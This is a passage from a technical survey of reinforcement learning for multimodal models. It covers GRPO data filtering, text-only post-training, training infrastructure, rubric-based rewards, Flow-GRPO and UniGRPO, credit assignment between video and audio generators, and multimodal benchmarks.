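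The developers kept only questions that the starting model answered correctly between 10% and 90% of the time, because groups of answers that are all right or all wrong give GRPO no training signal. They sampled 16 answers to each question. A model that is right 98% of the time will get all 16 right in 72% of groups, and the computation for those groups is wasted. At 90%, this happens in 19% of groups, and at 50% almost never. For questions about audio, the developers used a narrower range of 30% to 70%.

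This filter measures how difficult a question is, not whether answering it requires the picture or sound. A question that the model can answer half the time from its wording alone would pass, so developers still need to test the model with the picture or sound removed.

### Perceiving facts and combining them

In *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate perception from reasoning. They generated about 4,000 four-option questions about single facts in real videos, and nine models answered 94.7% of them correctly on average. They then combined facts from the questions that all nine models had answered correctly into about 5,000 harder questions. A two-step question might ask what a person was holding when a bell rang. Accuracy was 64.1% on two-step questions and 62.3% on three-step ones.

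Occasional misperception doesn't explain a drop this large. Even a model that missed each fact 5.3% of the time, independently, would have all three facts in 85% of cases. But some of the failures may still be perceptual, because a question about a single fact tells the model what to look for, whereas a combined question requires it to find the relevant moments itself. Supplying the facts in writing would help to separate these from failures to combine the facts. The models also differed widely, with Qwen3-Omni-30B answering about 76% of the three-step questions correctly and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B only 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

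The researchers next asked whether training can improve one ability without changing the other. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which a change to the model's parameters raises that loss fastest, and training steps go the opposite way. For Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, they computed one gradient, g_E, for the loss on single-fact questions and another, g_R, for the loss on combined questions. They then removed from g_R the part that lies along g_E:

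r = g_R − (g_R · g_E / |g_E|²) × g_E

The result is perpendicular to g_E, so a very small step along −r should improve reasoning and leave the perception loss on the training questions unchanged. The researchers built a projected perception step the same way. They compared original and projected steps of equal length on videos not used to compute the gradients. The table shows how much each step reduced each loss.

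| Step | Perception loss | Reasoning loss |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, original | 3.63% | 4.33% |
| Perception, projected | 2.70% | 0.36% |
| Reasoning, original | 2.08% | 7.36% |
| Reasoning, projected | 0.06% | 6.01% |

The projected reasoning step kept 82% of its benefit and had almost no effect on perception, so Cheng and colleagues conclude that the two objectives are partly separable. The 82% is weaker evidence than it looks. The two gradients overlap considerably, with an average cosine of 0.54, and for any two directions with that cosine, a projected step keeps √(1 − 0.54²), or 84%, of its predicted benefit.

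A control experiment shows more convincingly that perception and reasoning questions differ in what they train. The researchers split the perception questions into random halves and projected one half's gradient against the other's. On new videos, the projected steps kept 57–61% of their predicted benefit for their own half and 54–59% for the other. When the researchers projected the perception gradient against the reasoning gradient, and vice versa, the steps kept 72–85% of the predicted benefit for their own objective but only 6–13% for the other.

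These results come from small steps from one checkpoint of a small model. They also give no reason to expect that training on reasoning will harm perception, since the original reasoning step improved both reasoning and perception.

### Training on text alone

Cheng and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on multiple-choice questions about written scripts of videos, without the videos themselves. They first trained the model to imitate worked answers, then used GRPO with a reward that gave format a tenth as much weight as correctness. For comparison, they trained another copy on video and sound in both stages, using the same questions for GRPO. The image and audio encoders stayed frozen in both cases.

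The table gives the average of nine reasoning scores and of five perception scores, each out of 100. The last two rows add a short audio-visual stage to the text-only training, and their GPU-hours include every stage.

| Training | Reasoning | Perception | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.80 | 77.37 | – |
| Audio-visual | 47.37 | 79.07 | 654.5 |
| Text only | 49.39 | 76.41 | 284.2 |
| Text only, then audio-visual GRPO | 48.48 | 78.50 | 366.9 |
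| Text only, then audio-visual fine-tuning | 47.42 | 78.53 | 284.6 |

Text-only training improved reasoning more and used 56.6% fewer GPU-hours. Nearly all of that improvement came from GRPO, since the average after imitation alone was 39.92.

The two-point lead over audio-visual training is less well supported than the gain over the untrained model. More than half of the lead comes from one score, SocialOmni How, for which the language model Qwen3.7-Max judges the quality of a short reply. Without that score, the lead is 1.0 point. The two copies also imitated answers from different datasets, so they differed in more than modality.

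Text-only training also raised the reasoning average of three smaller models, by 7.7 points for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and by 5.1 and 3.2 points for two versions of Gemma 4. The evidence for larger models is weak. Qwen3-Omni-30B went through only the imitation stage, and its average rose by 2.6 points. That gain came entirely from its SocialOmni How score, which rose by 26.9 points, while the other eight scores fell by about half a point on average.

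Results depend on the kind of text used for GRPO. After the same imitation stage on general reasoning, training on video scripts raised the average to 48.91, compared with 44.64 after training on general and mathematical questions and 44.22 after training on questions about time. The scripts may work better because they require the model to keep track of people and events. They also resemble the tests, many of which are multiple-choice questions about videos.

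Those scripts describe real videos, so the data still depended on audio-visual material. To remove that dependence, the researchers had Qwen3.7-Max invent scripts for imaginary videos, along with questions and explanations. Training on these raised the average to 47.50, about as high as audio-visual training did. A developer could therefore get much of the reasoning gain without collecting recordings, at least for a model that already perceives single facts well.

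### The order of the stages

Text-only training lowered every perception score that Cheng and colleagues measured, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. The drop came from the imitation stage, where the perception average fell from 77.37 to 73.35. The average recovered to 76.41 during GRPO, although the model still received no pictures or sound, so imitation may have disrupted how the model answers more than what it perceives.

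A short stage of audio-visual GRPO, with about a tenth of the usual input tokens, raised perception above its starting level but lowered reasoning by 0.9 points. Supervised fine-tuning on a little audio-visual data restored perception just as well in 0.4 GPU-hours, but lowered reasoning by about two points. The fine-tuned model still matched one given full audio-visual training on reasoning and came within 0.6 points of it on perception, with less than half the computation.

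In *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*, NVIDIA follows preference optimisation on visual questions with reinforcement learning on text, then images, then all modalities together, and finally text again. During the text stages, it updates only the language model and freezes the vectors that represent its input tokens, to limit drift between stages.

The order of training also affects whether a model answers questions about sound by looking at the picture. In *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, GRPO with rewards for accuracy and format increased the picture's effect on the answers about twice as much as the sound's. Adding a reward for using the right modality did not solve the problem. Mixing clips with swapped soundtracks into the reinforcement learning data had less than a tenth of the effect of a separate training stage on such clips. When that stage came before GRPO, its effect lasted. The picture had more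 influence than the sound in 44 of 65 groups of audio questions before the stage, in 5 after it, and in 6 after the 8,274 steps of GRPO that followed.

### Evidence for training on video and sound

Ye, Yang and colleagues report in *Omni-Vinci* (2025) that GRPO works better with video and sound together than with video alone. They trained NVIDIA's OmniVinci model on 18,000 multiple-choice questions, sampling eight answers per question and rewarding accuracy and format. With sound, the accuracy reward rose faster and levelled off about 0.1 higher.

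That difference is in the training reward, and it would probably appear even if both versions learned equally well. An automatic pipeline generated the questions from captions that combined picture and sound, so a model without the soundtrack lacks the evidence to answer some of them. A fairer test would train one model with sound and one without, then give both the sound at test time. Reinforcement learning also added little to the finished model, whose average on three benchmarks rose from 53.73 to 54.52.

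Ye, Yang and colleagues did not train on text alone, so their results don't contradict those of Cheng and colleagues. We also can't tell from the scores which method is better, because the two papers report different baselines. Before any further training, Qwen2.5-Omni scores 47.45 on the Daily-Omni benchmark in one paper and 62.07 in the other. The better argument for audio-visual training is that perception improved only when the model received pictures and sound.

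PKU-Alignment's *Align-DS-V*, a 2025 model card from the group behind align-anything, reports transfer in the other direction, from vision to text. After the developers added image input to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a text reasoning model, its score on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, rose from 21.4% to 40.5%. Most questions have four options, so the original model did worse than guessing, which suggests a problem with the format of its answers or with the scoring. The gains on two other text tests were only 1.5 and 1.2 points.

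The model card includes no comparison with a version trained on extra text without images, so any further training might have had the same effect. It also appears to swap two rows of results, since it lists GPT-4o at 30.4 on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, while Ye, Yang and colleagues list 63.8. The result is interesting but poor evidence that training on images improves reasoning in text.

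### What the computing system has to handle

*Relax* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system for this kind of training, built at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu. A high-resolution image can take up 50 times as many tokens as the accompanying text, and a batch with a 30-second clip can take ten times as long to process as a batch of text. If every stage waits for the whole batch, one slow video leaves many processors idle. Large inputs combined with long answers can also exhaust memory and crash the run.

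Relax runs answer generation, reward calculation and policy updates as separate services that exchange data through a queue. The generator can pass on answers in groups of 32, for example, instead of waiting for all 256 in a batch. A sample's text and images can also move ahead while its video is still decoding. If a service that holds no model weights fails, the system restarts only that service, but a failure in the policy or the generator sends the whole run back to its last checkpoint.

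When the services run separately, the generator may use an older version of the policy than the one in training. Learning from answers that are too old can harm the policy, so the developer sets a limit on the gap between versions. With a limit of zero, the generator waits for each update. In a test with Qwen3-Omni-30B on images and audio, each step took 133.6 seconds with a limit of two versions, compared with 267.4 seconds when generation and training alternated on the same processors. Both runs reached a reward of about 0.93.

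Mixture-of-experts models need another correction. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The software for generation and the software for training round numbers slightly differently, so the router may choose different experts for the same token. GRPO then compares probabilities from different parts of the model. Relax can record the router's choices during generation and repeat them in training. In an experiment on text, this reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38% and added 1.9% to the time per step.

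The longest multimodal run lasted 2,000 steps on video clips of up to 30 seconds. The reward rose from about 0.75 to 0.93 and did not collapse, which is good evidence that the system is stable. However, Zhang, Ning and colleagues report only the training reward for this run, so it is unclear how well the model would answer questions about new videos.

*OmniReasoner* (2026) trains a model to use tools to find evidence in long videos. Its developers built their own training framework because existing ones, such as veRL, did not directly support audio input together with tool use.

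### Rewards for more than a correct answer

*SpeechGym* (2026), which trains voice assistants to use tools, observes that reinforcement learning on audio had so far targeted reasoning about single questions. A user who asks for help in a worried voice may want reassurance as well as a correct answer, but checking the response against an answer key cannot reward the reassurance.

Two developer reports from 2026 describe training in some detail, but neither clearly describes reinforcement learning from human preferences on audio or video input. The preference stage in *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* uses DPO with an additional loss, but its pairs contain only visual questions, and the labels record which answers were correct.

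According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), the model gave worse answers to spoken questions than to the same questions in writing, so its developers trained it to answer the spoken version as it had answered the written one. This should improve the content of the answers, but the target answers can't reflect the speaker's tone because they were generated from text. A later stage of reinforcement learning rewards the model for keeping to one language, maintaining a consistent persona and following instructions throughout a long conversation. These goals are closer to what users intend, but the report doesn't specify whether people, rules or another model supply the rewards. It mentions human preference labels only for the component that produces speech.

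Ji and colleagues did try preference-based PPO on questions about audio, but it hardly changed the scores.

*OmniVChat* (He, Chu et al., 2026) rewards several qualities of a reply at once. A user speaks to a camera, and the model receives the picture and sound and answers in text. An automated pipeline generated 5,600 training dialogues and wrote a tiered rubric for each. In one example, the user asks about the pattern on a mug, a red reindeer in silhouette. A reply in the wrong language scores zero. A reply that names the reindeer earns one point and can then earn one more each for "red" and "silhouette". Only a reply with both can earn the fourth point, for a relaxed tone. "It's a red reindeer" would earn two of the four points, or 0.5. The tiers give the more basic criteria priority without the huge weights that a simple sum would need.

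The full reward is

R = rubric + 0.5 × format + 0.1 × efficiency + 0.5 × style

where every part lies between 0 and 1. Efficiency is the rubric score per word, relative to other replies to the same prompt. Style covers natural speech and concise wording, among other things. Qwen3.7-Max judges both the rubric and the style. The training algorithm is GSPO, a variant of GRPO that compares the probabilities of whole replies instead of single tokens.

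The table gives rubric scores from 0 to 1 for Qwen3-Omni-30B before and after training. The emotion column covers the synthetic dialogues in which the model must recognise the user's feelings and respond to them. The last column is the total rubric score per thousand words.

| Version | Synthetic dialogues | Recorded dialogues | Emotion | Score per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.465 | 0.402 | 0.694 | 5.75 |
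| Full reward | 0.652 | 0.632 | 0.651 | 18.38 |
| Without efficiency | 0.697 | 0.691 | 0.813 | 7.12 |
| Without style | 0.661 | 0.632 | 0.719 | 13.70 |

The recorded dialogues come from 360 recordings of real people, so the improvement isn't limited to generated video. But training with the full reward made the model slightly worse at responding to emotion, whereas training without the efficiency term, which had a weight of only 0.1, made it much better. With the full reward, average reply length fell from 91.5 to 36.6 words during training, which probably left less room to acknowledge how the user felt.

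He and colleagues consider the full reward the best balance of correctness, efficiency and style. But the developers chose the weights themselves, and Qwen3.7-Max judged the replies in both training and testing. The scores therefore show that the model learned to meet written criteria as this judge applies them. The researchers could test whether people want the shorter replies by having users choose between the versions trained with and without the efficiency term.

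## Reinforcement learning when the model produces several modalities

GRPO needs the probability of each step towards an output, which a flow-matching generator doesn't provide because it follows a fixed path from its starting noise. Researchers solved this in 2025 by adding randomness to the path, and have since trained text and image generation together, and likewise video and sound. It is harder to work out how much a clip's picture and sound each contributed to its reward. Several methods from 2026 address this and improve synchronisation, but most of the evidence comes from automatic metrics, some of which were also used as rewards.

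### Adding randomness to flow matching

GRPO works unchanged on models that generate pictures as tokens, such as Chameleon. In flow matching, the starting noise determines every step the network computes. A developer can still generate a group of clips from different starting noise and score them, but there are no random choices along the way for training to make more or less likely. *AV-GRPO* (Xu, Yan et al., 2026) explains that the probability of a finished clip can be calculated in principle, but that this takes a lot of computation.

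*Flow-GRPO* (2025) replaces the fixed path with a random one that has the same distribution of samples at every noise level. Time t runs from 1, where the sample is pure noise, to 0, where it is finished. Each step is

next x = x + v × Δt − (s² / 2t) × n + s × ε

where v is the direction that the network predicts and Δt is the (negative) change in time. The term n = x + (1 − t) × v is the network's estimate of the noise in the sample, ε is fresh random noise, and s sets the size of the fresh noise. The first two terms are the ordinary step. The third removes a little of the old noise, and the fourth replaces it.

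Suppose s is 0.1 and t is 0.5, so the noise in the sample has a standard deviation of 0.5. Ignoring the ordinary step, the correction subtracts 0.1² / (2 × 0.5) = 0.01 from that standard deviation, leaving 0.49. Adding fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 brings the total to √(0.49² + 0.1²), or almost exactly 0.5. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) traces the general result to the Fokker-Planck equation, which describes how the distribution of a randomly moving quantity changes over time.

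Each step now has a bell-shaped distribution around a known mean, so its probability is easy to compute. For example, suppose a step draws one image value from a distribution with mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.10, and the draw is 0.60. If the finished image receives a high reward, training moves the mean towards 0.60. If the new mean is 0.52, a draw of 0.60 becomes e^((0.10² − 0.08²) / (2 × 0.10²)), or about 1.2, times as likely. GRPO uses this ratio as it uses the ratio of token probabilities in text.

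Later methods reduce the computation required. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026), which trains a speech generator, adds randomness only in a window of early steps and updates the model only on those steps. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) keeps the sampling path fixed and treats training as contrastive learning based on distances between samples.

### UniGRPO

*UniGRPO* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) combines this method with ordinary GRPO to train text and image generation together. It uses Bagel, an open model that writes text as tokens and generates images by flow matching. Given a prompt, the model writes a short plan and a more detailed description, then generates an image from them.

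The method treats the whole sequence as one decision process, in which every token and every denoising step is an action. Only the finished image receives a reward, which comes from a model trained on user preferences to judge how well an image matches its prompt. GRPO converts the rewards for a group of images into one advantage per image, which applies to every token and every randomised step that produced the image. The text and image objectives have equal weight.

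They made two changes to the image training. The first was to drop classifier-free guidance, in which a generator runs its network twice per step, with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference. Guidance makes images follow the prompt more closely, but it requires at least three runs per step when editing an image, and a conversation with several images multiplies that computation. In a test on the original Bagel, training without guidance led to equal or better rewards. But the researchers used guidance when they evaluated both versions, so the test doesn't show that the trained model can do without it.

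UniGRPO's second change was to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The usual KL penalty for an image step is the squared change in the predicted direction, divided by the variance of the added noise. If the variance is four times as large, the penalty for the same change is a quarter as large, so the policy can drift most where the noise is greatest. UniGRPO penalises the squared change equally at every step. With no penalty, the reward on validation prompts rose and then fell, and the images developed unnatural, oversaturated textures. With the KL penalty, grid-like artefacts appeared by step 250. The new penalty avoided both problems.

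The table compares versions that all write a plan before generating the image. The first score is the share of specific requirements that the images met across 150 prompts, as judged by a vision-language model. GenEval tests object counts, positions and attributes.

| Training | Requirements met | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.777 | 0.82 |
| GRPO on text only | 0.808 | 0.88 |
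| Flow-GRPO on images only | 0.821 | 0.86 |
| UniGRPO on both | 0.838 | 0.90 |

Training both parts gave the best result on each test. On the first, image training alone achieved 72% of the gain from training both, and text training alone achieved 50%, so the two partly substitute for each other. Training both beat image training alone by only 1.7 points, which is a small difference for a test with 150 prompts.

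Liu, Ye and colleagues say that training made the written plans more purposeful, but their own examples cast doubt on this. In one, the plan describes a boy holding a piece of wood and concludes "accurate; no alterations are necessary", although the model has not yet generated an image. Training does not penalize such a remark if the image turns out well, because the plan and the image receive the same advantage. The researchers acknowledge that a good image can follow from flawed reasoning, and suggest adding rewards for the intermediate steps.

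### Pictures as steps in reasoning

A model can also generate pictures while reasoning, such as a diagram with an extra line, before it answers in text. This makes credit assignment harder, because the reward for the answer arrives after several rounds of text and images.

*Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) extends joint training to such sequences. Its method, BRAID, treats each passage of text and each image as one upper-level action, made up of lower-level actions that are tokens for text and denoising steps for images. An advantage at the upper level applies to all the tokens or denoising steps below it.

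BRAID trains the text with GRPO but uses a different method for images, DiffusionNFT, which needs no step probabilities. It converts an image's advantage A into a weight between 0 and 1:

w = sigmoid(A / temperature)

The training loss pulls the network's predictions towards the image with weight w and pushes them away with weight 1 − w. At the start of an update, the net pull is proportional to 2w − 1. With a temperature of 1, an advantage of 0 gives no net pull, while an advantage of 1 gives w = 0.73 and 2w − 1 = 0.46.

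In BRAID, a vision-language model scores each image for accuracy, freedom from invented content, usefulness to the answer and risk of misleading the reader. BRAID normalises the four scores separately, adds them and combines the sum with the advantage from the final answer. Text receives only the advantage from the answer. The images therefore get more specific feedback, but their training also depends on which images the vision-language model rates as useful.

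The method raised Bagel's average over seven benchmarks by 5.73 points, with gains of 14.00 on SAT, a test of spatial reasoning, and 10.76 on V*Bench, which tests visual perception. These gains are measured against the original Bagel, so they don't separate the benefit of training the images from that of training the text.

#### Rewarding the transitions

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking*, leave the final answer out of the reward. They found that Bagel's text and images could become inconsistent in long chains of reasoning. In one maze, the model planned a route, drew a path through the walls and then wrote that the path avoided them.

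They divide the error into the difference between the picture and the instructions in the text before it, and the difference between the picture and its description in the text after it. The maze example has both, since the drawing doesn't follow the instructions and the comment doesn't match the drawing. A model judges both with a rubric.

Training has two stages, one for each kind of error. The first uses worked solutions whose pictures have been replaced with faulty ones, and trains the model to notice the fault and either ignore the picture or redraw it. The second uses Flow-GRPO to reward pictures that match the instructions, so it trains only the drawing and gives no reward for interpreting the finished picture correctly.

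The table shows accuracy on the four kinds of puzzle (%). The researchers trained a separate model for each.

| Model | Sokoban | Maze | Changing objects in a scene | Ball tracking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 16.7 | 10.1 | 45.3 | 29.3 | 25.4 |
| After stage 1 | 43.7 | 67.1 | 87.7 | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| After stage 2 | 50.0 | 70.6 | 90.7 | 72.7 | 71.0 |

Most of the improvement came in the first stage, which also taught the model to solve these particular puzzles, so the comparison with the original Bagel is weak evidence of how much training on faulty pictures helps. The second stage is a better test of rewarding the transitions. It added 3.8 points on average and helped on all four types of puzzle, but the percentages are consistent with only about 75 to 126 test puzzles per type, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

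#### Leaving the images out of the policy update

Generating a picture doesn't always help. *Beyond Generation and Accuracy* (Dong, Pan et al., 2026) tested models on 600 geometry problems that require an extra line or other construction. The table gives accuracy (%) with only the original diagram, with the model's own constructions added, and with a correct construction provided.

| Model | Original diagram | Own construction | Correct construction |
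|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with GPT-image2 | 69.8 | 71.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with an image editor | 43.0 | 36.0 | 46.0 |
| SenseNova-U1-8B | 43.8 | 37.3 | 50.8 |

The two smaller systems did worse with their own diagrams than with none. Correct answers also did not reliably indicate sound reasoning. For MathCanvas-7B, another model that draws its own diagrams, only 51.8% of solutions with a correct answer were free of reasoning errors.

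In response, Dong and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the text and only a penalty on changes to the image generator. A verifier checks each step of the written reasoning, and the credit for a step is

credit = a × (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0) − b × (error in the step)

If a and b are both 1 and a solution's answer is right, a sound step earns 1 and a faulty step earns 0. If the answer is wrong, a sound step earns 0 and a faulty step earns −1. Training then normalises the credits across all the steps in the group, so it can discourage a faulty step even when the answer was right.

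The finished model, GeoWeave-8B, was 25.3 points more accurate than SenseNova-U1-8B when both drew their own constructions. That gain includes the effect of three stages of supervised training, one of which used 200,000 edited diagrams. Leaving the images out avoids much of the difficulty of joint training, but it means the generator can't learn from the final reward which drawings help.

### When good sound hides a bad picture

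The credit assignment problem is easiest to see in video with sound. Suppose a generator makes four clips for one prompt, and separate scorers rate each clip's video and audio from 0 to 1.

| Clip | Video | Audio | Total | Advantage from total | Video advantage | Audio advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | +1.41 | −1.41 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.41 | +1.41 |
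| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Clip 1 has an excellent picture and clip 2 has excellent sound, but all the totals are equal, so GRPO provides no learning signal. With separate advantages, the generator can learn its picture from clip 1 and its sound from clip 2. Normalising each score separately before adding them together, as in *GDPO*, doesn't help because +1.41 and −1.41 still add to zero, so the two advantages have to update different parts of the model.

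This is possible in many generators because they process video and sound in separate networks that exchange information at each denoising step. OmniNFT (Zhang, Ma and colleagues) uses this structure to send each network the advantage for its own modality. *DreamX-Creator 1.0* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach for a generator with 7 billion parameters. Each of its two networks receives the advantage for its own modality plus a shared advantage for how well picture and sound fit together. Training also gives more weight to regions that affect synchronisation, such as mouths and objects that make a sound.

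Reinforcement learning lowered DreamX-Creator's DeSync, the automatic measure of timing errors, from 0.190 to 0.135, but the word error rate of generated speech rose from 11.1% to 12.3%. The rewards covered quality, consistency with the prompt and synchronisation, apparently without a separate check on the spoken words. A later step that increases the video's resolution undid about two thirds of the DeSync improvement, although it leaves the soundtrack unchanged and is designed to preserve the timing.

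The shared term only partly solves the problem, because it doesn't identify which output caused a mismatch. If a dog barks half a second before it opens its mouth, the error could be in either the picture or the sound. A low score for the match pushes both networks away from the outputs they produced, even if one of those outputs was correct.

### Holding one modality fixed

Xu and colleagues address this with AV-GRPO, which trains one network at a time. To train the video network, the method works as follows:

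1. Generate one clip and save its soundtrack at every stage of denoising.
2. Generate eight new videos that all use the saved soundtrack.
3. Score each video for quality, match with the prompt and synchronisation with the soundtrack.
4. Update the video network and leave the audio network unchanged.

After four training steps, the networks swap roles, and the method generates eight soundtracks for one fixed video. When the soundtrack is fixed instead, the method has to save every stage of it because the networks influence each other throughout denoising. If it saved only the finished soundtrack, the partly denoised sound could still differ between the videos.

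Fixing one modality also makes the synchronisation scores easier to compare. In an ordinary group, a clip could score well because its video happened to be easy to match. For example, a quiet beach is easier to match with sound than a dog that barks six times. When eight soundtracks share one video, the difficulty is the same for all of them.

Separate training also allows different settings for each network. The researchers set the added noise to 0.02 for video and 0.8 for audio, because too little noise limits exploration and too much disrupts denoising. They capped the noise in early steps, where it could overwhelm the signal. They also reweighted the video network's denoising steps, because the original Flow-GRPO objective made videos overexposed after a few updates. For audio, if a group's average score for matching the prompt falls below a threshold, training uses only that score until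 it recovers, so that cleaner sound cannot make up for a poor match with the prompt.

They trained LTX-2.3, an open generator with 22 billion parameters, on 5,760 prompts that vary in sound source, synchronisation difficulty and other respects. The table gives results on JavisBench. LoRA training needs fewer resources because it updates small added matrices instead of the full network.

| Measure | Before training | GDPO | AV-GRPO, LoRA | AV-GRPO, full |
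|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 5.855 | 5.870 | 5.816 | 5.902 |
| Audio quality | 5.097 | 5.406 | 5.633 | 5.798 |
| Picture and prompt (CLIP) | 0.318 | 0.313 | 0.330 | 0.327 |
| Sound and prompt (CLAP) | 0.408 | 0.431 | 0.449 | 0.468 |
| Picture and sound (ImageBind) | 0.212 | 0.224 | 0.236 | 0.247 |
| DeSync (lower is better) | 0.757 | 0.708 | 0.554 | 0.607 |

AV-GRPO did better than GDPO on nearly every measure, with the largest gains in sound and synchronisation. Visual quality barely changed, and it fell slightly with LoRA. On a second benchmark, VABench, full training reduced DeSync from 0.800 to 0.542, while the score for visual realism fell from 4.399 to 4.395.

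CLIP, CLAP and DeSync were also among the rewards, so improvements on them were expected. The ImageBind result is more informative because ImageBind was not a reward. The researchers report no human comparison. They trained the GDPO version with the same settings as AV-GRPO, so GDPO might do better with its own settings.

The method requires an extra clip for each group, and each network trains only half the time. But only the network being trained needs memory for training, so eight GPUs were enough to train the full model.

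Xu and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, alternating in this way converges to the best joint policy. Each update must find the exact optimum without disturbing the other network. Generation must alternate between complete videos and complete soundtracks, whereas LTX-2.3 normally denoises both at once. Neither modality may determine the other too completely. The proof measures this dependence with two coefficients between 0 and 1, and each round multiplies the bound on the remaining error by their product. If both were 0.99, halving the bound would take 35 rounds. Dependence is likely to be strong in clips where timing matters most, such as speech with visible lips.

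### Keeping only pairs with a clear winner

Liu, Zheng and colleagues avoid the credit problem in *JavisDiT++* through their choice of training data. Their form of DPO, described earlier, uses a pair only if one clip beats the other in picture, in sound and in the match between them. The four clips above would produce no pairs, because none beats another in both picture and sound.

The method replaces DPO's probabilities with prediction errors. The researchers add noise to a clip and measure the squared error, E, of the direction that the network predicts for removing it. A lower error means that the network fits the clip better. For each modality they calculate

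D = [E(winner) − E(loser)] − [E₀(winner) − E₀(loser)]

where E₀ is the error of the frozen starting model. The loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(−β_v × D_video − β_a × D_audio)

so training improves the fit to the winner relative to the loser, in both modalities. The formula also shows why mixed pairs do harm. If the winner has the better picture but the worse sound, training still pulls the audio towards the worse sound.

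For each of 30,000 prompts, the generator made three clips, and the researchers added the real clip that the prompt described. Automatic scorers then compared the clips, and a pair was kept only if all three scores favored the same clip. This strict rule left about 25,000 pairs. If the scores were independent, a random pair would pass one time in four, or one time in 16 with five scores.

The method relies heavily on the real clips, which were the winners in about 70% of pairs. The table shows the effect of removing them. FVD measures how much the generated videos, as a group, differ from real ones.

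| Choice of pairs | FVD (lower is better) | DeSync (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 221.3 | 0.807 |
| Best average score wins | 199.7 | 0.810 |
| Winner better on all three | 198.5 | 0.776 |
| Winner better on all three, no real clips | 234.7 | 0.833 |

Without real clips, training made the generator worse. The researchers suggest that the differences between generated clips were too small to learn from. Much of the benefit may therefore come from imitating real footage, and a developer needs a real clip for nearly every prompt. The strict rule made little difference to FVD.

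Three volunteers judged clips for 100 prompts without knowing which model had made each one, and the trained model's share of preferred videos was more than 25 percentage points higher. This comparison is useful independent evidence because the labels came from automatic scorers and real footage, not from human choices.

### Does conflict between gradients matter?

Abilities can also interfere with each other. If a model uses the same parameters to interpret and generate images, an update that helps one task may harm the other. Many designs are meant to reduce gradient conflict, where the gradients of the two losses point in opposing directions. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, tested whether this conflict predicts how well a model ends up doing both tasks.

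They trained very small transformers on grids of coloured squares. In the generation task, the model drew a grid from a description, and in the understanding task, it answered questions about a grid. They compared 63 configurations, covering every combination of seven ways to combine the gradients, three data mixes and three random seeds. They measured conflict a quarter of the way through training and compared it with the average of the two tasks' final accuracies.

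The correlations were weak, and the main ones could not be distinguished from zero. For example, the correlation for the size of the conflict was −0.20, with a 95% interval from −0.46 to 0.08. One layer of the network had a stronger correlation, −0.36, but this may be due to chance given how many measures were tested. The worst method never learned to generate a grid correctly, yet its conflict scores looked normal. The relative size of the two gradients helped identify runs in which generation failed, but it had no predictive value among the other runs.

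The researchers then removed the conflict directly, by subtracting the part of the generation gradient that lies along the understanding gradient. Average accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points, compared with a spread of 3.7 points between random seeds. But there was little conflict to remove, because the gradients were already almost perpendicular. The average conflict fell from 0.005 to 0 on a scale that runs to 1.

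The models had at most 6.7 million parameters and were trained with supervised learning, so the result may not apply to reinforcement learning on a large generator. With 63 configurations, the study could also have missed a moderate correlation. Jiang and colleagues cite one related finding from a larger model, Janus-Pro, which interprets and generates images. On that model, seven training strategies and two later corrections all changed the conflict, but none improved the match between the generated images and their prompts.

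Training loss was a better guide to average accuracy in the small models, with a correlation of −0.93 at the end of training and −0.42 a quarter of the way through. Loss is not a comparable guide in reinforcement learning, and the reward can rise while quality falls, so a developer would have to test understanding and generation separately during training.

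## Judging whether the trained model does what people want

A model can do well on separate tests of vision, hearing and drawing and still fail a user who needs them together. Suppose someone learning to crochet sends a photo of a tangled row and asks aloud what went wrong. A good reply uses both the photo and the question, and comes in a suitable form, perhaps text with a picture. Each part of the reply has to follow the request and agree with the others. An early benchmark, eval-anything, was meant to measure all of this in December 2024, but its generation score depended heavily on outside image and sound generators and on an unreliable judge. Newer benchmarks test the choice of output form and the reliability of judges more carefully, but the best judge in a large 2025 test still disagreed with people on about a quarter of difficult comparisons.

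### Eval-anything's test of understanding

Ji and colleagues built eval-anything to accompany their preference dataset. The half that tests understanding has 164 items, each with a written question, a picture or video, and an audio recording. They designed the items so that a model that misses any one input will get the answer wrong. In one item, the picture shows a frightened person, and the barking dog that frightened them is heard only in the recording.

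The questions are open-ended, so ten annotators answered each one. They also listed two keywords for what they saw and two for what they heard. GPT-4 compared each model's answer with these references and scored it from 1 to 10. The keywords helped GPT-4 check whether the answer reflected the picture and the sound.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received all the inputs, scored 6.11. GPT-4o, which apparently did not receive the recordings, scored 3.87, and the text-only Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.20. Answering the items well therefore seems to require more than the written question.

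### How eval-anything scores generation

The generation half measures three things:

- **Following instructions.** There are 100 prompts for each output modality, and every output gets a score from 0 to 10. GPT-4 and GPT-4o score text and images. For audio and video, two Qwen models answer multiple-choice questions about the output.
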